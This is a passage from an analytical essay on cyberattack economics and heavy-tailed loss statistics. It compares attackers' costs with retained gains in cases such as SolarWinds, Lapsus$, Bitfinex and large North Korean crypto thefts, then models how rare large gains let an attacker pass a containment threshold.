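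However, Lapsus$ may have spent more than this suggests. It advertised payments of up to $20,000 a week to phone company employees who would help it take over numbers. The advertisement doesn't prove that it paid anyone, but ten weeks at that rate would have cost $200,000. Some of the groups the board studied also bought stolen logins from criminal brokers, sometimes with cryptocurrency taken from earlier victims. Small attackers who had not accumulated much themselves could therefore buy or borrow what other criminals had built up over years.

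The group clearly gained access, but it is doubtful that it gained money. The hackers stole large amounts of source code, including about 37 gigabytes from one technology company. They also took two certificates from another company, and someone later used them to make malicious software look legitimate. The FBI told the board it had no evidence that Lapsus$ sold stolen data or that anyone paid it a ransom, though other experts told the board that some victims did pay. In at least one case, the attackers boasted about an intrusion while it was under way, and the victim cut off the theft.

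### What failed attempts do to the ratio

Lapsus$ failed in some of its attacks, and state groups also fail in some of theirs. Binance stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). A fair estimate of the resources used for the October theft should include some of those spent on failed attempts like these.

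Let G be the retained gain, C the cost of the attempt that succeeded, n the number of failures and F the average cost of each failure. Then

gain ratio = G / (C + nF)

This calculation assumes that G was $3.49 billion, C was $5 million, and the 57 stopped threats were the only failures. Leaving out the failures, the ratio is 698. If each failure cost $100,000 because it ended at an early step, such as an unopened file, total spending is $10.7 million and the ratio is 326. If each failure cost as much as the success, total spending is $290 million and the ratio is 12.

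So failures can shrink the ratio enormously and still leave it well above 1. At $5 million per attempt, the thieves would have had to make almost 700 attempts for each success before their costs equaled the gain. The count of 57 is crude, since it leaves out attacks on other exchanges and may include many minor incidents. But even if every failure cost as much as the success, the count would have to be too low by a factor of about 12 to change the conclusion.

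Failures matter more for a poor attacker, who may run out of money before an attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt costs $100,000 and has a 1 in 58 chance of success. An attacker with $200,000 can afford two attempts and has about a 3% chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker with $20 million can afford 200 attempts and has about a 97% chance.

Counting failures also changes how to read the Bitfinex case. Lichtenstein may have had few failures of his own, but other lone hackers presumably tried to rob exchanges and got nothing. If a hundred of them had each spent $50,000, lone hackers as a group would have spent about $5 million to gain $72 million, a ratio of about 14. That ratio is a better guide to whether such attacks pay on average, though a defender facing all hundred and one hackers would still have to deal with the one who succeeds.

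### Which gains exceeded the starting resources?

In some cases, we don't know what the attacker spent, so we can't compare it with what they gained. One example is the theft of about 4,000 bitcoin from Liquid Network, a payment network linked to Bitcoin. In September 2026, the attacker returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept almost 600 after the network's developers fixed the flaw, according to The Block's *Liquid Network attacker returns 3,400 BTC after bug fix* (2026). The coins the attacker kept were worth tens of millions of dollars.

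The dollar outlays below are the rough estimates made above, and the strict ratios rest on the holdings stated beside them.

| Case | Preparation | Likely outlay | Reach | Retained gain | Loose ratio | Strict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About 14 months | $10–100 million | Up to 18,000 organisations | Files and email from about 100 organisations | No price | Probably below 1 |
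| XZ Utils | About 28 months | $60,000–600,000 | Mostly test versions of Linux | None known | 0 | 0 |
| Bybit | At least 17 days | Unknown | $1.5 billion | About $1.4 billion | 140 if it cost $10 million | Unknown |
| Binance | About 5 months | $1–10 million | $6.34 billion | At most $3.49 billion | Up to 350–3,500 | Up to 1.7 if the group held $2 billion |
| Bitfinex, in 2016 | Months | $25,000–200,000 | $72 million | $72 million | 360–2,900 | 72 if he held $1 million |
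| Bitfinex, after forfeiture | Months | $25,000–200,000 | $72 million | Close to none | About 0 | About 0 |
| Lapsus$ | Unknown | Low, unless it paid insiders | Dozens of organisations | Source code and certificates, ransoms disputed | No price | Above 1 in access, unknown in money |
| chalk and debug | Unknown | Unknown | Over 2 billion downloads a week | About $20 | Probably below 1 | Below 1 |
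| Trust Wallet | About a month | Unknown | About a million users | Up to $8.5 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Liquid Network | Unknown | Unknown | About 4,000 bitcoin | Almost 600 bitcoin | Unknown | Unknown |

Bitfinex passes the strict test in 2016 unless Lichtenstein already had more than $72 million, and no reasonable guess about his savings is that high. Lapsus$ passes if access is the resource that counts, because a few teenagers with ordinary equipment got into companies with large security budgets.

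The SolarWinds attack passes only a loose test, because it is hard to argue that the stolen files were worth more than everything the SVR already had. The attacker who compromised chalk and debug probably fails even the loose test, since registering a web address for the phishing email could have cost more than the $20 the attacker received.

TraderTraitor's ratio is the hardest to estimate. The figure of 1.7 assumes that the group still held the whole $2 billion that North Korean hackers stole in 2025. If it had already passed that money to the government and kept only a working budget, the ratio is in the hundreds. If the government's own resources count as the group's, the ratio is almost certainly below 1, because even a poor state's army, industry and tax revenue are worth far more than $3.49 billion. The right ratio depends on who would spend any additional money. A theft group that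 must ask the state for its budget may be no better funded after a record theft than before.

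## How often does one compromise dwarf the rest?

The Bybit theft accounted for about 44% of all cryptocurrency stolen in 2025. The Binance theft in October 2026 was almost twice the 2025 total. Thefts on this scale have recently happened about once a year, but they are a tiny fraction of all compromises. Studies of other cyber losses also find that a few events dominate the total, but their estimates of how rare the very largest ones are differ.

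### Per attempt, per success and per year

A simple product connects three frequencies that are easy to confuse:

very large gains per year = attempts per year × share that succeed × share of successes that are very large

The last share is the frequency per successful compromise. Multiplying it by the share of attempts that succeed gives the frequency per attempt. The whole product is the frequency per year.

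Only one theft in 2025, from Bybit, exceeded $1 billion. How rare such a theft is among successful attacks depends on which attacks one counts. Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets that year, in an analysis that Asia Times republished, which would make the rate about one in 158,000. The security company Blockaid counts only verified attacks. It recorded 212 in the first half of 2026, about 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025, according to Unchained (2026). That implies about 62 attacks in 2025 and a rate of about one in 62, which is roughly 2,500 times higher.

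Almost no public data shows how often an attempt leads to such a compromise, because neither attackers nor most of their targets publish failures. Binance counted 57 suspected North Korean threats stopped in 2026, against one successful theft, which suggests a rate of about 1 in 58 for that exchange. But Binance decided what to count as a threat, and no comparable figure exists for other targets.

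Databases of losses and breaches show how successful compromises vary in size, so they help estimate what fraction of successes dwarf the rest. Yearly theft totals and insurance claims help estimate how often such compromises happen per year. A model of one attacker needs that attacker's own yearly rate, which is lower than the rate for all attackers combined.

### Cryptocurrency thefts

The $1.5 billion theft from Bybit made up more than half of what exchanges and other cryptocurrency services lost to thieves from January to early December 2025. Chainalysis put all cryptocurrency thefts in that period at $3.41 billion, slightly more than the $3.38 billion of 2024, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). Thieves took $713 million of this from personal wallets, so services lost about $2.7 billion. The three largest thefts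 accounted for 69% of the services' losses, but the second and third largest together came to only about $360 million.

The largest theft of 2025, from Bybit, was more than 1,000 times the median theft, the widest gap Chainalysis had recorded. The median apparently excludes thefts from personal wallets, since those averaged only about $4,500 and Bybit lost over 300,000 times as much.

Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) put the Binance theft at about 1.9 times the total for 2025. The theft also made up most of the 2026 total. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributed $7.4 billion of thefts in 2026 to North Korea by 30 October, or 85% of the worldwide total, which implies a total of about $8.7 billion.

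| Period | Total stolen | Largest theft | Largest theft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.8 billion | At most $0.78 billion | At most 20% |
| 2025, to early December | $3.41 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion | 44% |
| January to June 2026 | About $1.1 billion | KelpDAO, nearly $0.3 billion | About 27% |
| January to October 2026 | About $8.7 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | About 73% |

In some years, no single theft dwarfs the rest. OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023) reports a record total for 2022, but thieves took only $776 million in October, the worst month, so no single theft can have made up more than about a fifth of the year's total.

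Two thefts in April made up most of the money lost to crypto attacks in the first half of 2026, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, which also found a record number of attacks. The security company Immunefi counted 207 attacks in the same period, the most it had ever recorded, but total losses were $972 million, less than half those of a year earlier, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*.

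Losses fell only because the 2025 total included the Bybit theft. *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits* (Batycka, 2025) reported that TRM Labs counted 75 attacks and $2.1 billion in losses in the first half of 2025. Without Bybit, those losses were about $0.6 billion, so losses outside that one theft rose in 2026. A reader of the headline totals in June 2026 would have concluded that cryptocurrency theft was shrinking, but the largest theft on record happened four months later.

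### One attacker's record

North Korea's record comes closest to a single attacker's history, although several groups contributed to it. TRM Labs counted 100 incidents since 2017, worth $12.8 billion. Five of them (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) brought in $9.1 billion, or 71%. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each.

The Binance theft, on one evening in October, nearly doubled the average haul from North Korean thefts. The 99 earlier incidents, over nearly ten years, had averaged about $65 million. Including Binance raised the average to $128 million.

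Only two of the successful thefts, Bybit and Binance, exceeded $1 billion, which is 2% of the total and about one every five years. With two events, a standard 95% interval for that rate runs from one every 16 months to one every 40 years. The rate may also be changing, because both thefts came in the last two years. Chainalysis found that North Korean hackers stole a record amount in 2025 with 74% fewer known attacks than the year before.

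### Losses of every kind

Cryptocurrency may be a special case, since one signature can move billions of dollars. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) covers a much broader commercial database of 132,126 events between 2008 and 2020. Only 4,667 events, or 3.5%, had a known loss above zero. Of these, 85% cost less than $2 million, 1.4% cost more than $100 million and 0.17% cost more than $1 billion. The costliest 0.5%, about 23 events, cost roughly as much as all the others combined.

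The 0.17% is about eight events, or 1 in 590 of those with a known loss. If none of the events with an unknown loss cost $1 billion, those eight are 1 in 16,500 of all events in the database. They occurred at a rate of about 0.6 per year, or one every 20 months.

Many of these events, such as computer failures, had no attacker. The largest category, with 1,916 of the 4,667 known losses, covers cases such as a company contacting people or publicising their personal information without permission. But the pattern also holds among the 858 malicious data breaches, where the average loss of $22 million was 44 times the median.

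### Why breach sizes vary so much

Maillart and Sornette estimated a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for breach sizes, which means that a breach ten times as large is about one-fifth as common. They also found that the number of breaches per year rose faster than exponentially until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the mix of small and large breaches stayed the same throughout. The mix was also the same for companies, schools and universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

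They traced the exponent to the sizes of the victims. The number of organisations larger than size S falls roughly as 1/S, a pattern known as Zipf's law. In a sample of universities and listed companies, the largest losses grew roughly as S to the power 1.3, where S was the number of employees. A loss of more than V records is therefore possible only at organisations larger than about V^(1/1.3), and the share of organisations that large falls as

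V^(−1/1.3) ≈ V^(−0.77)

An exponent of 0.77 is within the error of the measured 0.7. Differences between the victims can therefore explain the heavy tail without any assumption about the attackers' skill or wealth. The thefts from Bybit and Binance fit this explanation, because each was as large as the balance of the wallets the thieves could empty.

### Events with many victims

A single supply-chain attack can hurt thousands of organisations, so a study that treats each victim separately will understate it. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, looked only at events with at least two victims. An earlier dataset has just 24 cyber catastrophes in about 30 years, with six in the last decade, which is too few to fit a distribution. So the study added smaller events of the same kind, assuming that large and small ones follow the same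 pattern.

Henderson and colleagues used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated claims and those that belonged to a shared event. They found that over 5,000 claims came from more than 150 shared events. They then checked 600 of the labels by hand and found four mistakes.

Insurance payouts are a poor measure of an event's full cost, because policies have upper limits and many claims were still open. Henderson and colleagues therefore used the number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims. All four events in the period known to have cost about $1 billion or more were among the ten with the most victims. MOVEit, in which attackers exploited a file-transfer program, had the most. The others were Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike. The number of victims matches cost only loosely, since CrowdStrike cost the most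 but had the third-most victims.

The best fit was a probability density proportional to x^(−1.74), where x is the weighted number of victims. The chance of an event larger than x falls with an exponent one smaller, so b = 0.74. The share of events that remain after a tenfold increase in size is

10^(−0.74) ≈ 0.18

and an event ten times as large is therefore about 5.5 times rarer. The paper's equation 5 contains a misprint here. It gives the exponent as −1.74, which would make the share 0.018 and the larger event 55 times rarer, but the printed answer of 0.183 requires −0.74.

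The study estimated the return period of larger events, which is the expected time between events of at least a given size. It drew 10,000 random samples from its own data, fitted a curve to each and averaged the results.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 27.8 years | 40.2 years |
| 100 times | 205.9 years | 621.0 years |
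| 250 times | 474.1 years | 1,904.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 906.1 years | 4,486.4 years |

The estimates are very uncertain, and for events at least ten times as large as MOVEit, the standard deviation is larger than the estimate. The average return periods are also probably too long, because a few samples with unusually thin tails give enormous values. If b were exactly 0.74 and a MOVEit-sized event came every 4.2 years, one 100 times as large would come every 127 years instead of every 206.

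The historical record also suggests a shorter return period. Henderson and colleagues counted nine events between 1998 and 2026 that were at least ten times as costly as MOVEit, taking MOVEit's cost as $1 billion. That is about one every three years, while their model predicts one every 28. They replied that 82% of the losses in the historical record came between 1998 and 2004, and that victim counts do not translate exactly into money. Both points are fair, but the first also limits the study's forecast, because five years of claims cannot establish the rate of large events over the next two centuries if that rate could change so much within three decades.

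### Does the average exist?

When b is below 1, as in both of these studies, the mathematical average is infinite. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite average in complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices the countryside and the edges of cities. Of 208,037 complaints from 2015 to 2019, 60,985 stated a loss. Above about €10,000, the losses followed a power law with b = 1.24.

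Their other estimates are less clear. Fitting the same losses by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, gives b of about 1.02 (range 0.97 to 1.08). A third method gives about 1.04 (range 0.73 to 1.82). Both ranges include values below 1, so neither rules out an infinite average. Dacorogna and colleagues preferred their own method because its curve follows the largest losses more closely. But that curve still gave too low an estimate of the loss that only one complaint in 200 exceeds: 13 times the average, when the true figure was 25 times.

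Most complaints in the French data came from individuals, and 87% of the losses above €500 were frauds. People's savings vary much less than companies' assets. If the sizes of victims shape the tail of the loss distribution, as Maillart and Sornette's argument implies, fraud against individuals should have a thinner tail than intrusions into organisations. A finite average loss from fraud is therefore weak evidence that the average loss from intrusions is also finite.

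The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, is a stronger challenge to the infinite average. Large losses can still dominate the total, but each tenfold increase in size reduces their frequency by a larger factor than the last, and the average is finite. When Henderson and colleagues compared the two distributions on their claims data, the lognormal fitted better, but the difference was too small to mean anything. They kept the power law partly because they wanted a worst case.

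The losses in the database also look more lognormal than power-law. Between $2 million and $100 million, the share of events above a given loss falls as if b were about 0.6, and between $100 million and $1 billion it falls as if b were about 0.9. Under a power law b would stay constant, whereas under a lognormal it would rise in this way. Shevchenko and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve with a median of $108,000 and an average of $16.8 million, which puts about 0.2% of losses above $1 billion, close to the 0.17% in the data.

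The two shapes give similar estimates for losses of the sizes seen so far, but they diverge for larger ones. A loss of more than $100 billion is about 260 times rarer than one of more than $1 billion on the lognormal curve, but only 30 times rarer on a power law with b = 0.74. Nobody has enough data at that scale to choose between them.

| Study | What it measured | b | How much rarer a tenfold larger event is |
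|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Personal records lost per breach | 0.7 ± 0.1 | About 5 times |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims per shared event | 0.74 | 5.5 times |
| Shevchenko and colleagues | Dollars lost, from $100 million to $1 billion | About 0.9, rising with size | About 8 times |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Euros lost per complaint | 1.24, or about 1.0 by other methods | About 17 times, or 10 |

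No victim can lose more than it has, so in practice an infinite average means that the average depends on the largest possible loss. If losses start at $1 million and cannot exceed $10 billion, the average with b = 0.74 is about $28 million. Raising the limit to $100 billion nearly doubles it, to $54 million. With b = 1.24, the same change raises the average only from $4.6 million to $4.8 million.

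The dispute over which curve fits best therefore matters mostly to people who need an average gain per compromise. Whichever curve is right, one compromise in the loss database dwarfed the rest.

### A victim's loss is not an attacker's gain

All of these databases record what victims lost, and some of the largest losses benefited no attacker. The CrowdStrike event, for example, was a faulty software update, not an attack. Losses in the broader databases can also include legal costs, fines, lost business and damaged reputations, none of which give an attacker more resources.

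Even in a direct theft, the thieves don't keep everything they steal. Freezes took about 45% of the Binance haul. Chainalysis described a further loss in the first hour, when the thieves rushed to get ahead of a freeze by swapping $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether, giving up 12% of that money in about 20 minutes.

Recorded losses can also understate the attacker's gain. A spy agency may gain a great deal from stolen files even when the theft causes the victim little loss that an insurer would record. Loss databases would show SolarWinds mainly as bills for investigation and repair.

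The number of records or victims is no better a measure of attackers' gains, since Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of records affected and the money lost. The exponents of 0.7 and 0.74 therefore describe how widely compromises spread. The distribution of what attackers keep could have a thinner or heavier tail.

### Missing events

Victims do not report most small attacks. Dacorogna and colleagues cite an estimate that the French police received one complaint for roughly every 250 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. If victims reported the same share of attacks at every size, the yearly count would be about 250 times too low, but the estimate of b would still be right.

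But larger events are probably more likely to become public, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose that an event ten times as large is twice as likely to enter the records. The measured b is then too low by log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. Correcting for this would raise Henderson and colleagues' 0.74 to 1.04, which would make the average finite. The factor of two is invented, but it shows that a fairly mild reporting bias could make a finite average look infinite.

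Estimates also differ between firms. Blockaid's figures imply about 62 attacks in all of 2025, while TRM Labs found 75 in the first six months. Chainalysis estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, but TRM Labs' figures imply $5.4 billion. The difference of over $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the Bybit theft, probably comes from disagreement about which thefts to blame on North Korea.

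Trends over time are even harder to interpret. The number of events in the loss database rose from 4,800 in 2008 to 16,800 in 2016 and then appeared to fall, which Shevchenko and colleagues attributed to reporting delays. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) questioned whether data breaches had been growing, since a heavy tail can produce an apparent rise when the underlying process has not changed.

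Near misses are almost entirely absent from loss data, where the XZ Utils backdoor would count as zero. Asia Times describes a smaller case from September 2025, in which attackers tricked a user of Venus, a cryptocurrency lending service, into giving them control of a $13 million account. After monitoring software raised an alarm, Venus paused its service within 20 minutes, and the user had the money back within 12 hours. Venus's members also voted to freeze $3 million that the attackers still controlled, so the attackers lost money overall. A catalogue of completed thefts would omit this attempt, which any estimate of the success rate per attempt needs to include.

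The records also miss successful intrusions that nobody has found. Exchanges notice when billions of dollars disappear, so the records of large thefts of money are probably close to complete. Stolen access is harder to notice because the victim still has everything it had before. SUNBURST went undetected in thousands of networks for almost nine months, so a count of large compromises taken in November 2020 would have missed it.

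## What happens to a growth model when jumps are added?

With jumps in the model, an attacker whose holdings shrink in almost every month can still pass the containment threshold, because a single gain may raise its holdings from almost nothing to above the threshold. The expected time until such a gain depends mostly on the tail exponent b and on whether gains add to the attacker's holdings or multiply them.

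### The equation with jumps

The simplest version keeps the growth-rate equation and adds a second term:

dx = (g − c)x dt + dJ

J(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

- x is what the attacker holds, g is its growth rate and c is the defenders' removal rate.
- dx is the change in x over a very short time dt.
- N(t) is the number of successful compromises up to time t. They come at random, on average λ times a year.
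- Yᵢ is the retained gain from the i-th compromise.
- J(t) is the sum of these gains, and dJ is zero except at the moments when a compromise succeeds.

The gains are independent draws from one distribution. For a power law with a smallest gain of m, the chance that a gain exceeds y is

P(Y > y) = (m/y)^b

If c is greater than g, the attacker's holdings shrink between jumps, as they did in the old model, but after each jump they start from a higher level. If the holdings halve every six months (c − g ≈ 1.4 per year), defenders need five years to undo a thousandfold rise.

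Comparing g with c therefore still shows whether defenders will eventually undo a gain, but no longer shows how large the attacker's resources will get first. That peak matters if removal stops working above some level.

When b is above 1, a contained attacker's average holdings equal λ times the mean gain, divided by c − g, so faster removal lowers them in proportion. When b is 1 or less, the mean gain is infinite, so the average holdings are infinite too, at any removal rate.

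### One large gain or several smaller ones?

According to the single big jump principle, a very large sum of gains most likely comes from one of them:

P(Y₁ + … + Yₙ > x) ≈ P(largest gain > x) ≈ n P(Y > x), for large x

Mathematicians first formulated it in 1964, according to Höll and Barkai (2021), in *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments*.

The reason is easiest to see with two gains, where the smallest possible gain is 1 and b is 0.74. Two gains can total more than 1,000 if one exceeds 1,000 or both exceed 500. Each gain has a 0.006 chance of exceeding 1,000, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.012. The chance that both exceed 500 is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is less than a hundredth as likely.

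This advantage disappears if gains follow an exponential distribution. The chance of a gain above x is then e^(−x/a), where a is the mean, so two gains both above 500 are exactly as likely as one particular gain above 1,000. If gains follow a bell curve, a large total is much more likely to come from two equal gains than from a single large one.

The principle has two conditions. The gains must be independent, so that the size of one tells you nothing about the next, and their common distribution must be subexponential. Lehtomaa (2018), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, gives the usual definition of the second condition:

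P(Y₁ + Y₂ > x) / P(Y₁ > x) → 2 as x grows

The sum of two gains is then only twice as likely as a single gain to exceed a very high level, because in practice one of the two has to exceed that level by itself.

Power laws meet this condition, but so do some lighter distributions, such as the lognormal and the stretched exponential. Burioni and Vezzani studied the stretched exponential, which falls off faster than any power law. Whether cyber losses follow a power law or a lognormal is disputed, but the principle holds in both cases. The choice of distribution does affect how often very large gains happen. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, a 2026 paper on estimating the risk from software flaws, uses a lognormal for losses and concedes that this understates the extreme tail.

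The restriction to large x matters. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019) point out in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* that the principle holds for every tail exponent, even above 2, where ordinary totals follow a bell curve. When the exponent is above 2, the principle describes only totals so large that they hardly ever occur.

With b = 0.74, this holds at much more ordinary levels. Over a year of twelve gains, the chance that the total exceeds 1,000 is about 7.9%, and the chance that a single gain exceeds 1,000 is 7.0%. So when the year's total exceeds 1,000, a single gain exceeds it alone about 89% of the time.

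### How long until one gain passes the threshold?

Let the smallest gain equal the attacker's starting resources, and let the containment threshold be 1,000 times as much. The attacker completes one successful compromise a month. (North Korean hackers together managed about ten known thefts a year, by TRM Labs' count.) The exponent that Henderson and colleagues fitted to events with many victims was 0.74, which gives

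P(Y > 1,000) = 1,000^(−0.74) ≈ 0.006

That is one gain in 166, or about one every 14 years.

| Distribution of gains | Chance that one gain passes the threshold | Average wait for one attacker | Average wait for the first of 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, b = 0.74 | 0.006 | 14 years | 7 weeks |
| Power law, b = 1 | 0.001 | 83 years | 10 months |
| Power law, b = 1.5 | 0.00003 | About 2,600 years | 26 years |
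| Exponential with the same median as b = 0.74 | About 10⁻¹¹⁸ | Practically never | Practically never |

The exponential row has the same typical gain as the first row, about 2.6 times the starting resources. Someone who had seen only a dozen ordinary compromises would have trouble telling the two distributions apart, yet the thousandfold gain is a realistic danger under one and practically impossible under the other.

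Although the average wait is 14 years, defenders may have much less time to prepare. Each month carries the same small risk, so the attacker has a 7% chance of passing the threshold in the first year and a 30% chance within five.

Having 100 independent attackers matters much more to a defender who must contain them all than to any one attacker. With b = 0.74, each attacker still waits 14 years on average, but about seven of the 100 pass the threshold in the first year. With b = 1.5, the chance that a single attacker passes the threshold is negligible, but one of 100 might pass it within a career. In the exponential case, adding attackers makes no practical difference.

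These waits are very sensitive to b, which nobody knows precisely. The estimate of 0.74 describes numbers of victims, not retained gains, and a modest reporting bias could have lowered it from a true value of 1.04. If b is 1.04, the average wait is 110 years instead of 14.

The assumed smallest gain matters less. If that gain is only a tenth of the starting resources, the wait with b = 0.74 rises to 76 years.

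### When a gain multiplies what the attacker already has

In that example, the size of a gain has nothing to do with the attacker's wealth. It depends on the victim, as it did at Bybit and Binance. Suppose instead that each success multiplies the attacker's holdings by a random factor M, because a richer attacker can use the same opening on a larger scale. After n successes the attacker holds

x × M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ

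Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, but the principle doesn't apply because the logarithms are not subexponential. If M follows a power law with exponent b and a minimum of 1, the chance that ln M exceeds z is e^(−bz), so ln M is exponentially distributed. A large rise is then more likely to come from several moderate steps than from a single large one.

| Successful compromises | Chance of a thousandfold rise, b = 0.74 | Chance that a single factor is at least 1,000 |
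|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.024 |

With three successes, about five-sixths of the thousandfold rises happen without any thousandfold step. After twelve successes, a thousandfold rise is about 99% certain.

How evenly growth is spread across the steps depends on the distribution of the factors. Frisch and Sornette (1997), in *Extreme deviations and applications*, showed that for a wide class of distributions, an extreme product comes from factors of roughly equal size. Lognormal factors behave this way, so if two of them produce a thousandfold rise, each is most likely about 32.

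Growth factors that follow a power law are a borderline case. Their logarithms are exponentially distributed, and Lehtomaa's result for exponential variables implies that every split of the total logarithm between two steps is equally likely. In half of all thousandfold rises over two steps, the larger factor is therefore below 178 and the smaller one is above 5.6.

For the same b, multiplying gains are far more dangerous than additive ones, but they give more warning. With b = 0.74, the attacker's holdings typically grow almost fourfold with each success. If successes come monthly, defenders have to take back about 74% of the attacker's holdings each month to keep the total level. The attacker passes through intermediate levels, and a growth rate measured over the early steps would predict the later ones fairly well.

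Even a defender who removes more than that cannot rule out a long run of successes by the attacker. *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* examines a quantity that shrinks on average under random multiplication, while something keeps it from reaching zero. An attacker's knowledge could have that effect, since defenders cannot confiscate it. The quantity has a power-law tail, and the paper traces the tail's exponent to extreme excursions against the downward drift rather than to average behaviour.

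The exponent μ is the positive number for which the average of (monthly factor)^μ equals 1. If defenders remove 90% a month and M has b = 0.74, then μ is about 0.51. The attacker's holdings therefore have a heavier tail than any single month's factor, because runs of months of growth add to the effect of large individual factors.

Random jumps can also work against the attacker if some of them are losses. A 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the original. *Stochastic SIR Levy jump model with heavy tailed increments* (2019) includes such shocks in an epidemic model and finds that they lower the basic reproduction number, which determines whether the disease persists. The model still has a growth threshold, but at a corrected value. If an attacker's gains and losses are both proportional to its size, volatile growth may therefore typically be slower than steady growth with the same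 average.

Real attackers probably combine both patterns, because they can spend money on more attempts even when the size of each gain depends on the victim. In the model, the jump rate λ then rises with the attacker's resources x, so one large gain makes the next arrive sooner without making it larger.

Biologists have studied a similar mixture in populations that spread across new territory. *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal* (2014) explains that populations usually spread at a constant speed when migrants move only short distances, but even rare long jumps can speed up the spread drastically. A migrant that lands far away founds a new colony, which expands and sends out its own migrants.

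This acceleration depends on the migrants surviving. In species that need a minimum density to reproduce, long-distance migrants arrive too thinly spread and die out, according to *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (2015). Similarly, most of the backdoors that the SVR planted through SolarWinds led to no further access because the SVR never used them.

### How long does a contained attacker stay contained?

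Physicists have a well-developed theory of how random shocks push a system out of a stable state. They usually picture the system as a ball in a valley. The slope pulls the ball back towards the bottom, as removal brings an attacker's holdings back down, while random shocks move it around. The ball escapes the first time it passes the valley's edge.

*First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel, 2007) compares the average escape time for four kinds of shock. In the table, D is the distance to the edge divided by the typical size of a shock, and the results hold when D is large.

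| Kind of shock | How the average wait grows | Effect of doubling D | Usual route out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps with a power-law tail | Like D^b | Wait rises 1.7 times if b = 0.74 | One big jump |
| Jumps with a stretched exponential tail, e^(−u^α) with α < 1 | Roughly like e^(D^α) | Exponent rises 1.4 times if α = 0.5 | One big jump |
| Jumps with a lighter tail, α > 1 | Exponentially, with an exponent slightly more than proportional to D | Exponent slightly more than doubles | Several large jumps together |
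| Continuous bell-curve noise | Exponentially, with an exponent proportional to D² | Exponent quadruples | A gradual climb |

Under bell-curve noise, the average wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier the ball has to climb. If the wait is 1,000 months, doubling the height raises it to about a million months. Stronger removal makes the slope steeper and the barrier higher, so for a defender who faces only small shocks, a modest improvement in c makes the wait vastly longer.

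Under power-law jumps, the height of the barrier drops out of the leading term and only the distance to the threshold matters, because the attacker crosses in a single jump instead of climbing gradually. In the worked example, doubling the removal rate would hardly delay the first crossing. Moving the threshold twice as far away would lengthen the average wait only from 14 years to 23.

Faster removal still helps after an attacker crosses the threshold, unless the threshold is the point where defenders can no longer remove anything. An attacker who jumps past 1,000 stays above it for an average of 1/(b(c − g)) years, which is about one year when defenders halve the attacker's holdings every six months. Doubling c − g cuts this to about six months.

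A related theorem applies when defenders take back a fixed amount each month instead of a fixed share. *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem* (Zachary, 2014) gives a short proof of how a sum of heavy-tailed steps behaves when the steps are negative on average. The sum drifts down, and if it ever reaches a very high level, it generally does so through one large jump. The result requires the attacker's mean gain to be finite, so that removal can exceed it. With b = 0.74 the mean is infinite, so no fixed monthly amount is enough.

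These results all describe limits, and the theory assumes each shock is independent of the ball's position. They are more reliable for showing how the wait changes with stronger defences than for estimating its length in years in any real case.

### Growth that looks like compounding

A heavy-tailed distribution of gains can make an attacker's total gains accelerate even if the attacker never improves, never reinvests and makes the same number of attempts every year. Maillart and Sornette calculated this effect for stolen personal records.

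After n gains, the largest is typically about the size that one gain in n exceeds. Setting n × (m/y)^b equal to 1 and solving for y gives

y = m × n^(1/b)

When b is below 1, the few largest gains make up most of the total, so the total grows at the same pace as the largest gain. If successes come at a constant rate, the number of gains n is proportional to time t, and the total grows roughly as t^(1/b). With b = 0.74, the exponent is 1.35, so ten times as many gains produce about 22 times the total. The total grows faster than the number of gains because a longer series has more chances to include a very large gain.

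With one success a month and a smallest gain of 1, the typical largest gain rises as follows:

| Time | Typical largest gain so far | Forecast from the first two years, assuming compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29 | 29 |
| 2 years | 73 | 73 |
| 4 years | 190 | 480 |
| 8 years | 480 | 20,000 |

An observer who saw the increase from 29 to 73 might conclude that the attacker was growing by 155% a year. The forecast for year eight would then be about 40 times too high. A real series rises in irregular steps, so an observer who measures between two steps will see almost no growth and might forecast too little.

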